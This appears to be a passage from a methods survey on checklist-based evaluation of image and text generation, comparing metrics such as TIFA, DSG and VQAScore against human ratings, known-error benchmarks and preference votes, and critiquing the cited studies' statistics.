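Later results are mixed. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing in online shopping, combines scores for several abilities on each task. On 68 tasks, equal weights agreed with human preferences 82.5% of the time. Learning one set of weights for all tasks raised agreement to 85.2%, learning a set for each category raised it to 87.1%, and learning a set for each task raised it to 89.0%. The gain seems to come largely from fitting the weights to the task, which requires preference data that many users won't have.

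*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the questions and answers fixed and changed only how they were combined. Neither a tree nor a more elaborate weighting scheme consistently improved results. This weakens the case for TOWER's approach, but it doesn't test equal weights, because even the simplest version used a model's 1-to-5 rating of each question's importance. Refining such rough weights may not help much.

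Someone without preference data will probably gain more from identifying the one or two most important requirements than from setting precise weights for all of them.

### What a score of 0.85 can mean

An average of 0.85 could come from a model that does 85% of its tasks perfectly and fails completely at the rest, or from one that gets something wrong on every task. If a single mistake makes an output useless, only the first model produces usable outputs.

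Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, each with a five-question checklist. A score of 0.85 means that 75 of the 500 answers are no. The number of flawless outputs can then range from 25, if each no belongs to a different output, to 85, if 15 outputs fail every question. The table gives the same calculation for other checklist lengths.

| Questions per output | Fewest flawless outputs | Flawless if failures are independent | Most flawless outputs |
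|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 72% | 85% |
| 5 | 25% | 44% | 85% |
| 8 | 0% | 27% | 85% |
| 20 | 0% | 4% | 85% |

For long checklists, then, readers can learn almost nothing from a score of 0.85 about how many outputs are usable as they are. A benchmark can fix this by also reporting the all-or-nothing score, which needs no new questions or answers. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search for financial information, reports three figures: the pooled share of its 701 requirements that are met, a score with weights set by experts, and the share of its 123 questions on which an agent meets every requirement.

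But few users need everything to be right. Suppose a program will split the hotel reviews wherever it finds the word "CUSTOMER". If the labels are missing, the program fails and the text is useless. If the only fault is that one review has two sentences, hardly anyone will mind. Both texts pass seven of the eight questions, so they both score 7/8 when the score is the share of questions passed, and zero when a text must pass them all. Neither rule separates the useless text from the usable one.

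*The Hitchhikers Guide* measures this problem with failure score retention, the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one essential requirement and meeting all the others. With *n* equally weighted questions, it is 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.875 for the eight-question hotel checklist and 0.94 for a checklist of eighteen. Adding questions about minor details therefore reduces the penalty for failing an essential requirement.

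*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint slides, deals with this by marking some checks as critical. Failures on the other checks can lower the score by only a limited amount, set by a parameter of 0.3. For the hotel text, the person running the program would mark the "CUSTOMER" labels as critical, while someone who only wanted to read the reviews probably wouldn't. The instruction is the same for both, so a question writer who sees only the instruction can't know which failure matters most.

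## Agreement with human judgments

Papers on checklists often report that their scores agree with people. That can mean at least four things, each with its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Raters agree with each other | Several people grade the same outputs, with and without a checklist |
| Scores track overall ratings | Researchers correlate checklist scores with people's 1-to-5 ratings |
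| Scores put known errors in order | An image with more mistakes should get a lower score |
| Scores predict preference | People should choose the output with the higher score |

Agreement among raters on the yes/no answers is not evidence that the checklist ranks images the way people would. Suppose a prompt asks for a blue motorcycle. One image shows a blue motorcycle by chipped doors in flat, dull light, and another shows a red motorcycle in a beautiful composition. Raters could agree on all five answers for each image, and the checklist would rank the blue one higher, yet most people might still pick the red one.

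### Raters with each other

The main evidence that checklists help people agree is the INFOBENCH experiment, in which three experts reached a kappa of 0.532 with checklists and 0.284 with overall ratings. Qin and colleagues write that the improvement shows particularly in the hard set, but their own figures have the larger gain on the easy one:

| Instructions | Overall ratings | Checklists | Gain |
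|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25) | 0.241 | 0.537 | 0.296 |
| Hard (25) | 0.302 | 0.493 | 0.191 |
| All (50) | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.248 |

With 25 instructions in each set, the difference between the two gains could easily be chance. The overall gain is less likely to be chance, but the 500 pairs of responses behind it are not independent. Five models answered each of the 50 instructions, which makes ten pairs per instruction, and each of the 250 responses appears in four pairs. The experts' work on these instructions cost about $1,416, and Qin and colleagues say they stopped at a tenth of the benchmark because of the expense. The fixed order of the two tasks may also explain part of the gain.

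This kappa compares results for pairs of responses, so experts can disagree on individual yes/no questions without lowering it. For example, one expert might fail a hotel text because a review is too long, and another because the summary is weak. If both score it below the other text in the pair, this counts as full agreement.

TIFA's human data point the same way. Hu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is interpreted much like kappa. Two people agreed more when answering questions about an image (α = 0.88) than when rating how well an image matched its prompt (α = 0.67). This isn't a controlled comparison, because the questions covered 126 images and the ratings 800, and picking an answer is a different kind of task from placing an image on a scale.

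Checklists also seem to make language models agree with each other more. Lee and colleagues ran CheckEval with 12 evaluator models and report that average agreement among them rose by 0.45. This is useful when one evaluator has to be replaced with another. It is weaker evidence of agreement with human judgments, since models trained on similar text can agree on the same mistake.

#### One wrong answer can break a tie

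Qin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's checklist scores pick the same winners as the experts' scores. GPT-4 matched the experts on 89% of single questions, but on pairs of responses the match was much lower:

| Result for a pair of responses | GPT-4 | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Same result as the experts | 59.0% | 51.6% |
| A tie became a win, or a win became a tie | 38.0% | 34.7% |
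| The wrong response won | 3.0% | 13.7% |

GPT-4 almost never reversed which response won. Its errors mostly created or broke ties, which takes only one wrong answer. If two hotel texts each meet seven of eight requirements and GPT-4 wrongly marks one text as failing another requirement, the tie becomes a win for the other text. A lead of one question on a single instruction is therefore weak evidence that a response is better, even when the answerer is fairly accurate.

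### Scores and overall ratings

Most papers on image generation test their metric by correlating it with human ratings from 1 to 5. Hu and colleagues used 800 images, made by five generators from 160 prompts, and averaged two people's ratings of each image. They tried TIFA with five different models answering the questions and compared it with CLIPScore and with metrics that caption the image first.

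| Metric | Answerer's accuracy on single questions | Spearman's ρ with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA with mPLUG | 84.5% | 0.597 |
| TIFA with BLIP-2 | 81.0% | 0.559 |
| TIFA with GIT | 79.1% | 0.545 |
| TIFA with OFA | 77.1% | 0.496 |
| TIFA with ViLT | 76.1% | 0.493 |
| METEOR, the best caption-based metric | | 0.340 |
| CLIPScore | | 0.332 |

Even with the weakest answerer, TIFA correlates with human ratings much better than CLIPScore does, and the correlation rises with the answerer's accuracy. No metric could reach 1.0, because the raters disagree with each other. If a single rater's reliability is about 0.67, the average of two raters has a reliability of about 0.80, and a perfect metric would correlate with that average at only about 0.9. A correlation of 0.597 is therefore closer to the maximum than it appears, though this calculation is rough.

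However, the rating instructions favoured TIFA, because raters had to count missed elements. If an object was missing, they also had to count its attributes, activities and relations as missing. A rater who followed these instructions would mark down an image with a missing motorcycle for the motorcycle's colour as well, as DSG's dependency rule does. The experiment shows that TIFA clearly agrees better than CLIPScore with people who count mistakes, but it can't show how well TIFA agrees with people who are simply asked whether the picture fits the prompt.

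#### The same metric with new raters

Cho and colleagues collected new ratings for the same 160 prompts and five generators and tested three ways of writing questions with three answerers. The figures are Spearman's ρ.

| Answerer | TIFA's questions | VQ²A's questions | DSG's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-large | 0.352 | 0.212 | 0.463 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.460 | 0.426 | 0.442 |
| PaLI | 0.431 | 0.207 | 0.571 |

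With the new raters, TIFA with mPLUG scored 0.352, compared with 0.597 in its own study. That is below METEOR at 0.379 and not far above CLIPScore at 0.276.

The new raters are unlikely to explain the whole drop. If they had been much noisier or had used very different standards, the other metrics' correlations should have changed a lot too, but CLIPScore's fell by only 0.056 and METEOR's rose by 0.039. The answerer is a more likely cause. Cho and colleagues cite two different models under the name mPLUG, so they may not have used the same one as Hu and colleagues. Whatever the cause, TIFA's correlation of 0.6 with human judgments depends on the particular questions, answerer and raters used.

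DSG's advantage also depends on which model answers the questions. It leads clearly with PaLI but is slightly behind TIFA with InstructBLIP. Most of its lead with PaLI comes from certain prompts. On COCO photo captions, DSG reached 0.53 and TIFA 0.30, while on DrawBench prompts, TIFA was slightly ahead, 0.59 to 0.56.

All these correlations pool images from different prompts, which can make a metric look better than it is. If generators nearly always succeeded with "a dog" and nearly always failed with a prompt that names six objects, the number of words in the prompt would correlate with the ratings. But word count can't help someone choose among several images generated from the same prompt.

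Newer question-answering models have probably raised the correlations with human judgments. With Qwen3.5-27B answering, Ramos and colleagues' checklists reached about 0.76 on the TIFA prompts and 0.67 on GenAI-Bench. These figures are only roughly comparable with the older ones, because the checklists also use different questions from TIFA and DSG.

#### Ratings of written text

For text, Lee and colleagues found that CheckEval's scores correlate strongly with human ratings. They compare the two on one quality at a time, such as fluency, which is easier to match than a single verdict on a whole response. A broad quality can still be hard to match. BinEval, for example, had weak results on relevance. On whole responses, ComplexBench's checklists agreed with annotators on only 61.4% of pairs.

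### Scores and known errors

Although ratings are a matter of opinion, some comparisons have a correct answer. An image with a red motorcycle and the right doors matches the prompt better than one with a red motorcycle and freshly painted doors, however important a viewer thinks the paint is.

In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) built T2IScoreScore, a benchmark based on comparisons of this kind. It has about 2,800 images arranged in 165 graphs, one per prompt. A graph for the motorcycle prompt could start with correct images and branch to two groups, one with a red motorcycle and one with fresh paint. Both branches would lead to a group with both errors. The benchmark never compares the two single-error groups with each other, because people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

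The images come from three sources. For most graphs, the researchers chose the errors in advance and generated images to show them. Other graphs use stock photographs. The hardest graphs use images with unplanned mistakes, which image generators made when given the prompt.

Saxon and colleagues measure three properties of each metric. *Ordering* is Spearman's ρ between the number of errors and the score along each path through a graph. *Separation* is how little the scores of neighbouring groups overlap. *Distance* is the average drop in score from one group to the next, in standard deviations of the metric's scores. The table multiplies all three by 100.

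| Metric | Ordering, all graphs | Ordering, generators' own errors | Separation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 89.7 |
| TIFA with mPLUG | 71.0 | 68.2 | 80.6 | 92.4 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 92.3 |
| DSG with mPLUG | 70.4 | 58.4 | 78.4 | 94.2 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 | 110.2 |

With mPLUG, neither TIFA nor DSG orders the images better than CLIPScore. With GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, both do somewhat better than CLIPScore overall, but on errors the image generators made themselves, TIFA only matches it and DSG beats it by less than four points. Saxon and colleagues conclude that the question-based metrics do not significantly beat CLIPScore, although the version with GPT-4V needs roughly a million times as much computation.

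This is a surprisingly poor result for a checklist. If every question and answer were correct, each extra error would turn at least one more yes into a no, and the ordering would be perfect, so any score below 100 must come from faulty questions or wrong answers. The score depends heavily on which model answers the questions. With the same DSG questions, ordering ranges from 29.5 with Fuyu to 79.6 with GPT-4V. Some answering models also do well only on obvious mistakes. InstructBLIP with DSG's questions scored 85.1 on errors the researchers had planned and 62.0 on errors the image generators made on their own.

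#### Two measures with opposite biases

The ordering measure slightly favours checklists because it treats images with the same number of errors as tied, and checklists often produce ties while CLIPScore hardly ever does. For four images with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a perfect result, but scores of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 give only about 0.95, although they also put every better image above every worse one. Saxon and colleagues note this bias and find it all the more striking that CLIPScore does about as well as the checklists.

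The separation measure gives the opposite result, by a larger margin. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the share of each group that scores at or below a threshold and takes the largest difference across all thresholds. Suppose three correct images score 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, and three with a red motorcycle score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The difference is largest at a threshold of 0.8, which covers one third of the correct images and all of the red-motorcycle images, so the separation is 0.67.

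With groups this small, a metric can get a high separation by luck. If the scores were random decimals, two groups of three images would have an average separation of 0.57. Two groups of one image each would always have a separation of 1, because two random decimals are never equal. A checklist can give both images the same score, such as 0.8, and then the separation is 0. The statistic also ignores direction, so a metric that scores the worse group higher gets the same separation as one that scores it lower. CLIPScore's 90.7 is far above what luck would produce, but its lead over the checklists on this measure is weak evidence of which metric is better at detecting errors.

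On distance, which doesn't have this problem, DSG with GPT-4V has a clear lead.

There is no human baseline. Saxon and colleagues suspect that people who rated each image from 1 to 5 might not do much better than the metrics, but that people told to count the errors would do well.

They also write that better answerers bring diminishing returns, and that moving from mPLUG to GPT-4V added less than one point on the image generators' own errors. But their table shows gains of 1.3 points for TIFA and 14.6 for DSG, so only TIFA's gain was small. Answerers have improved a great deal since GPT-4V, especially at answering no when a detail is missing, which this test requires. DSG would probably rank these images better with a current model answering its questions.

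#### Do the metrics measure faithfulness at all?

Ross and colleagues tested CLIPScore, TIFA, DSG and the tool-based VPEval against more basic conditions. A metric of faithfulness should depend on both the prompt and the image, and it should add something to existing metrics. They found that none of the four met all the conditions.

Ross and colleagues found that on COCO captions, the more questions a prompt had, the lower its images scored, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.97 for the three question-based metrics. They suggest that writing the questions may be enough to predict the score, without answering them.

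That conclusion goes too far. Prompts with more questions tend to ask for more, and generators do worse on them, so a good metric should show the same trend. The paper also reports the same correlation for all three metrics on each set of images. That would be very unlikely if the correlations were computed over single images, so they were probably computed over averages, one for each number of questions.

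The correlation for real photographs was also −0.93, even though length alone doesn't make a caption match its photo less well. Some of the decline must therefore come from the questions, the answers or the captions. The decline may be small, since rank correlations don't measure its size. Hu and colleagues found that TIFA scores for COCO photos stayed about the same as the number of objects in the caption rose.

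Ross and colleagues also looked for a link between the scores and "visual properties", such as how easily a word calls up a mental image. They found almost none and took this as a sign that the metrics depend too little on the image. But these properties describe the words in the prompt, so a metric could score every image perfectly and still show no such link.

Their experiments with altered inputs are more informative. Scores fell when the researchers used random images, scrambled the word order of the questions, or replaced the VQA model with CLIP as the answerer. The metrics therefore depend on the wording of the questions as well as the image, and the VQA model adds something that CLIP can't.

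The three question-based metrics, TIFA, VPEval and DSG, correlated fairly strongly with one another and only weakly with CLIPScore. Reporting all three therefore does not provide three independent measurements. For a paper that already uses two of them, adding CLIPScore probably provides more new information than adding the third.

Ross and colleagues used BLIP-2 to answer the questions, so their results describe the metrics as they were in early 2024. A better answering model would not remove the skew they criticized in the expected answers, because that skew comes from how people write the questions.

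### Scores and preference

Ban and colleagues compared their checklist scores on *Arena-T2I Hard* with the public Arena leaderboard, where users see two images for a prompt and vote for one. They conclude that a high rank in the votes does not guarantee faithfulness. Their main example is Recraft V4, which ranked 29th on the leaderboard and fourth on their benchmark.

The contrast is slightly smaller than it sounds, because the leaderboard has many more systems than the 11 in the study. Recraft ranked tenth in the votes among those 11.

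| System | Checklist score | Rank by checklist | Rank by votes among the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 3 | 2 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 4 | 10 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 7 | 9 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 8 | 6 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 9 | 8 |
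| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 10 | 5 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 11 | 11 |

The rankings by votes and by faithfulness are clearly related, with a Spearman's ρ of about 0.64. The same three systems lead both, and the same one comes last. But a system can rank much higher in one than in the other. Most of the disagreement comes from Recraft and Hunyuan, and without them ρ would be about 0.87.

Ban and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people sometimes put looks ahead of details. One of their prompts makes this plausible. It asks for a portrait of a young woman with many specific features, including two pupils in each eye, a particular tattoo on her right collarbone, and rings in her lip and nose. The best system's image failed about 17 of the 74 checklist questions, including the one about the pupils, which a voter comparing two such portraits is unlikely to check.

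Differences between the prompts may also explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it. The votes cover everything users ask for, while the benchmark consists of unusually long and crowded requests, so a system might be good at ordinary prompts and bad at these. But on DSG's much shorter prompts, the checklist ranking correlates with the votes at about 0.62, almost the same as on the hard benchmark.

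DSG's own benchmark has become so easy that it barely separates the best systems. All 11 systems scored between 0.837 and 0.946, and nine scored above 0.91. On Arena-T2I Hard, the gap between first and last is 33 points, three times as wide. The wider spread also makes differences between kinds of prompt easier to see. Recraft had the highest score on portraits (0.881), and scores on prompts that mostly ask for written text ranged from 0.471 to 0.906. These figures are less certain than the overall ranking because they come from only 45 portrait prompts and 21 text prompts.

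#### Training on one score or the other

Training gives a stricter test. If faithfulness and preference were nearly the same thing, training a generator to raise one should raise the other.

Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on their checklist score and on two preference scores. A preference score comes from a model trained on many human votes to predict which image people will choose. Training on the checklist raised the checklist score by 8% and left the preference scores unchanged. Training on HPSv3, one of the preference scores, raised the HPSv3 score by 33% and lowered the checklist score by about 14%.

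The effects on a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, were similar but smaller. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% and lowered PickScore, the other preference score, by 2.5%. Training on PickScore alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1%. Training on both raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. The paper doesn't explain why training on both improved faithfulness more than training on the checklist alone.

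Adding the two scores directly can fail because one may vary much more than the other. If the images for one prompt differ by about 0.05 in checklist score and by about 0.5 in preference score, differences in the sum come almost entirely from the preference score. Ban and colleagues therefore put the scores on a common scale before adding them. For each prompt, they subtract each score's average over that prompt's images and divide by its standard deviation. This beat a plain weighted sum only narrowly, winning 51.3% of the comparisons.

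A preference score is a model's prediction of what people like, and training can raise it without improving the images. Gemini-3-Flash compared the trained versions of Stable Diffusion with the original, judging faithfulness and quality together. The version trained on HPSv3 won only 32.9% of the time, although its HPSv3 score had risen by a third. The version trained on a combination of four popular preference scores won 38.2% of the time.

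People preferred the combined method to training on PickScore alone in 56.2% of comparisons. This is the most direct evidence that the checklist adds something people notice, but with about 300 prompts, the result is only just distinguishable from an even split.

Ban and colleagues also tested whether a checklist could measure how good images look. They replaced PickScore with about ten questions per prompt, written by Gemini, about qualities such as lighting and composition. The images were slightly worse, by 1.7 points, and training took about ten times as much computation. Replacing the questions about faithfulness with 15 general ones, the same for every prompt, lowered the score by 3.4 points. Checklists seem to work best for measuring what the prompt specifies, while a model trained on votes can assess what looks good with less computation.

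#### Stronger generators

The October 2026 study by Ban, Hsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with FLUX.2-dev, a much stronger generator. Two models judged whether each trained version's images were better than the original's on 1,000 prompts from real users. The preference model used in the rows that include preference was trained on about five million Arena votes.

| Trained on | Wins according to Gemini-3.5-Flash | Wins according to GPT-5.4 |
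|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness checklist | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus questions about unrequested additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |

Training on the checklist alone made the images worse overall. They lost fine detail, and some also lost the style or scenery the prompt requested. Questions such as "Is there a lamp?" don't measure how well the lamp is drawn, so training didn't reward the generator for keeping its images attractive.

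Even with preference added, training on the checklist could lead to images with things the prompt hadn't requested. For a prompt describing children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the version trained on both scores also put a solid wooden horse on the table, perhaps because an obvious toy is easier for the answerer to recognize. Questions about unrequested additions discourage this. They helped most when Ban, Hsu and colleagues used them only for prompts that require strict adherence, which gave a win rate of 64.2%. The win rate was 60.5% when they were used for every prompt, partly because they removed harmless background detail.

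The measured benefit of these extra questions depends on the judge. The gain is 5.3 points with Gemini and 0.4 with GPT-5.4. When PickScore is the preference model, the gain is 0.4 points with Gemini and 7.4 with GPT-5.4. For another generator, Ideogram 4, the judges differ on whether training on preference and faithfulness was an improvement. Gemini chose the trained version 40.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 chose it 57.9% of the time. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained each version once and report the best of its five saved stages, chosen on the same prompts used for the comparison, so differences of a few points may not appear in a second run.

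Users of the Arena site also voted on images from some of the trained generators, without knowing which system made each one. The final version of FLUX.2-dev, an average of two trained models, scored 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, that 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The trained Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, which corresponds to winning about 53%.

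These votes are the best evidence that people like the results of training with a checklist. They don't show how much the checklist contributed, because every trained version that voters saw had learned from preference, faithfulness and the questions about additions together. A vote between a generator trained on preference alone and one trained on preference plus the checklist would measure that contribution more directly. Arena Intelligence, the company that runs the leaderboard, also produced both studies and supplied the votes behind the preference model.

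## Many small questions or one question about the whole

A model can also grade an image without a checklist. It receives the image and the full prompt and answers one question: do they match? This takes one call instead of a dozen, and no question writer can lose a detail along the way. The case for splitting the request anyway rests on three premises:

1. A request is a sum of parts that a grader can check separately.
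2. Models answer small questions more reliably than large ones.
3. The share of parts that pass measures what people mean by success.

### Is a request the sum of its parts?

The hotel instruction comes close, since a reader can count the reviews without looking at the summary. In other requests, much of the meaning depends on how the parts are arranged. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests this with 400 cases. Each has two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a picture for each caption. The paper gives the example of "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree".

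A checklist for the first caption would have three questions: Is there a tree? Is there a shopping cart? Is the tree in the shopping cart? The wrong picture passes two and scores 0.67. Only the last question distinguishes the two pictures, and it repeats the whole caption, so splitting the caption gains nothing.

Still, a checklist can in principle handle word order if it includes a question about how things are arranged and the answerer gets it right. The risk is that the question writer leaves that question out or separates a property from the person or object it describes, as happened with the happy caller and the angry person sitting down.

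### Are small questions easier to answer?

*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats that uses DRFR for its scores, argues that a verdict on one criterion is easier to obtain than a single score that combines every criterion. Separate questions may also reduce the halo effect, in which a grader who likes one quality of a text marks its other qualities too generously. *Autorubric* (2026) and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) both judge criteria one at a time for this reason.

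But a model can still get a small question wrong. When Lin and colleagues put DSG's questions about Winoground pictures to the model LLaVA-1.5, it answered yes to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was no. More questions also mean more chances for a mistake, and *RubricEval* (2026) warns that mistakes on single items carry through to the final score.

Khan, BG and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, tested whether a small question helps a model answer a larger one. The model, BLIP-2, answered a question about a picture, wrote and answered a simpler sub-question, and then answered the original question again. On one dataset, the smaller version of BLIP-2 corrected 7.8% of its wrong answers this way but changed 10.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. It had been right about half the time, so its accuracy fell by roughly 1.5 percentage points.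 When it reconsidered only the third of the questions it was least confident about, its accuracy rose by 1.2 points, but Khan and colleagues chose that cutoff because it gave the best result on the same data.

For text, there is stronger evidence that splitting can help if the judge splits the right thing. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had models judge whether a reference answer supported another answer fully, partially or not at all. Of the 400 ASQA answers, half were complete and half left out part of the reference. The table shows how often each judge chose the right label.

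| Judge | One overall judgment | Splits the answer into claims | Splits the reference into claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

As with summaries, questions drawn from the reference can reveal what an answer left out, unlike questions drawn from the answer itself. TIFA, DSG and INFOBENCH draw their questions from the request, which is the equivalent of splitting the reference. Splitting the reference also used only 28% to 29% more tokens than the overall judgment.

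However, the test favours that method, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping only half of the reference's short answers, and checking a list of reference claims is an almost perfect way to detect the missing ones. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by a looser standard of completeness, splitting the answer beat the overall judgment for every judge, so the best method depends on what the label is supposed to measure.

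### Do the parts add up to success?

One instruction in INFOBENCH is to write a recommendation letter of around 250 words. Suppose the checklist covers the length, the student's name, two strengths and an example of each. A letter could pass every item, for a score of 1.0, and still read badly. It might repeat a stiff phrase in every paragraph, jump from one strength to the next, and praise the student so faintly that an admissions officer takes it as a warning.

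Adding "Does the letter read well?" would help, but that question is about the whole letter, and as one of six or seven equally weighted items, it would hardly affect the score. A defender of checklists could reply that the score measures only whether the letter follows the instruction. That is reasonable to measure, but it is narrower than what most people mean by a successful letter.

### VQAScore: one question about the prompt

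Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore in 2024 as a replacement for image checklists. It inserts the whole prompt into a fixed question: Does this figure show "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors"? Please answer yes or no. The score is the probability that the model gives to yes. With *i* for the image, *t* for the prompt and *q*(*t*) for the question made from it,

VQAScore(*i*, *t*) = P("Yes" | *i*, *q*(*t*)).

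If the model gives yes a probability of 0.3 for the red motorcycle, the image scores 0.3.

Lin and colleagues compared VQAScore with three checklist methods on Winoground, using the same answerers throughout. For each case, every method scored two captions against two pictures. The strictest measure, the group score, counts a case as correct only if each picture scores higher with its own caption and each caption scores higher with its own picture. Random scoring would get 16.7% of cases right, and crowd workers got 85.5%.

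| Answerer | TIFA | VQ² | DSG | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 14.5% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.5% | 10.0% | 15.5% | 29.8% |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 16.0% | 14.0% | 9.8% | 46.0% |

VQAScore did better than guessing with every model used to answer its question, and no checklist method did. Its lead was largest with CLIP-FlanT5, which Lin and colleagues had trained for this purpose.

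VQAScore differs from TIFA and DSG in two ways, though. It uses one question about the whole prompt, and it scores with probabilities instead of counting definite answers. Counting definite answers can easily give two captions the same score, which Winoground treats as a failure, while probabilities rarely tie. Ramos and colleagues later measured the effect of this second difference. With Qwen3.5-27B answering one fixed set of questions, switching from probabilities to definite answers lowered the group score from 64.8% to 48.5%. A good part of the 2024 gap therefore probably came from the definite answers rather than from splitting the prompt.

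On simpler prompts, the gap was often smaller. With LLaVA-1.5 answering the questions, VQAScore beat DSG by only 1.6 to 3.4 points on three datasets where the task was to separate images people had judged faithful from the rest. But it led by 12 points on TIFA160, where the task was to rank pairs of images as people did.

*GenAI-Bench* tested how well DSG and VQAScore pick the best of nine images that DALL-E 3 made from the same prompt. People rated a randomly chosen image 4.03 out of 5 on average. DSG's picks averaged 4.12 and VQAScore's 4.25, while perfect picks would have averaged 4.61. The two methods were practically tied on basic prompts, and VQAScore's advantage came from prompts that involved counting, comparison or logic.

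The same study found that VQAScore miscounted large groups, overlooked small details and misread ambiguous wording, for example by taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs. A checklist should handle small details well, because each one gets its own question.

### The same comparison on a 2026 model

Ramos and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3.5-27B as the answerer for every method. Their own method, DEPICT, combines the two approaches:

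DEPICT score = 0.5 × checklist score + 0.5 × VQAScore.

In the table below, Soft-TIFA is a plain average of the probabilities of a yes answer to DEPICT's questions. The first three columns give Spearman's ρ with human ratings.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Winoground group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5% |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8% |
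| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5% |
| DEPICT's gain over the best of the others | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.011 | −1.0 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | 0.016 to 0.028 | −0.002 to 0.040 | −0.013 to 0.031 | −3.8 to 1.3 |

DEPICT has the highest correlation on all three sets of human ratings, but only its gain on GenAI-Bench is clearly above zero. The intervals for the other two gains and for the small loss on Winoground include zero. Ramos and colleagues are also testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. They did set the equal weights in advance, and the exact weights matter little, since any weight between 0.32 and 0.82 on the whole-output question beat either half alone on all three sets of ratings.

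The test was repeated with ten other models as answerers. Across all 11 models and five benchmarks, DEPICT came first in 43 of 55 comparisons, and its lead was statistically significant in 23 of them. Eleven of those 23 were on NegBench, which tests negation, and none were on RichHF-18K.

#### Where splitting costs accuracy

Neither approach is better on every benchmark. Soft-TIFA beats VQAScore on TIFA160 but loses to it on the others. The rating instructions may explain part of this, because TIFA160's raters had to count missed elements, while GenAI-Bench's raters scored how well the image matched the description.

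On GenAI-Bench, the checklist seems to trail VQAScore mostly because some of its expected answers are wrong. Soft-TIFA's correlation is 0.661 on prompts that need only basic skills, close to VQAScore's 0.685, but it falls almost to zero on prompts with a negation, where VQAScore still reaches 0.534. Once DEPICT's agreement rule corrects the expected answers, the checklist half alone comes within 0.03 of VQAScore on the whole benchmark.

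On Winoground, however, the corrected checklist scores 65.8%, almost ten points below the whole-output question, so splitting still does worse when the meaning depends on word order. Letting the model reason before it answers raises DEPICT's group score on this benchmark from 74.5% to 80.0%. But reasoning also pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which creates ties, and on a sample of GenAI-Bench it lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.727 to 0.677.

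#### Why combining the scores helps

The checklist and the whole-output question make different mistakes. On GenAI-Bench, they disagree about which of two images is better in 19% of pairs. In those pairs, the whole-output question is right 53% of the time, the checklist 47%, and the combined score 60%. Across all pairs, the combined score is therefore right on a little over one more pair in a hundred than the whole-output question alone.

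*JoLT* (2026), a study of high-resolution image generation, also suggests that these metrics aren't interchangeable. It compared nine measures of how well images match their prompts, including DSG and VQAScore. Their average pairwise correlation was 0.245, and the only strong correlations were between two versions of the same metric. A generator could easily look better on one metric and worse on another.

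### Do checklists help models judge text?

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested checklists with eight judge models (GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters). The judges picked the better response in 885 pairs and rated 250 INFOBENCH responses from 1 to 5. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six styles, including shorter, longer and more specific ones.

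The judges answered the checklist questions and then gave their own overall verdict, so the score was not simply the share of yes answers. The study therefore tests whether answering small questions first helps judges make an overall judgment, but not whether the answers can simply be combined into that judgment.

Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a judge needs a checklist only when it is unsure. They had each judge evaluate every case ten times without a checklist, then used a checklist only where the ten verdicts varied enough. They compared this selective use with always using a checklist and never using one, for all 48 combinations of judge and checklist style. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations on pairs and in none on ratings.

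When comparing pairs, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, so even an imperfect checklist was usually better than none. When giving ratings, every judge did better with some checklists than with none, and worse with others. No style of checklist was best for every judge.

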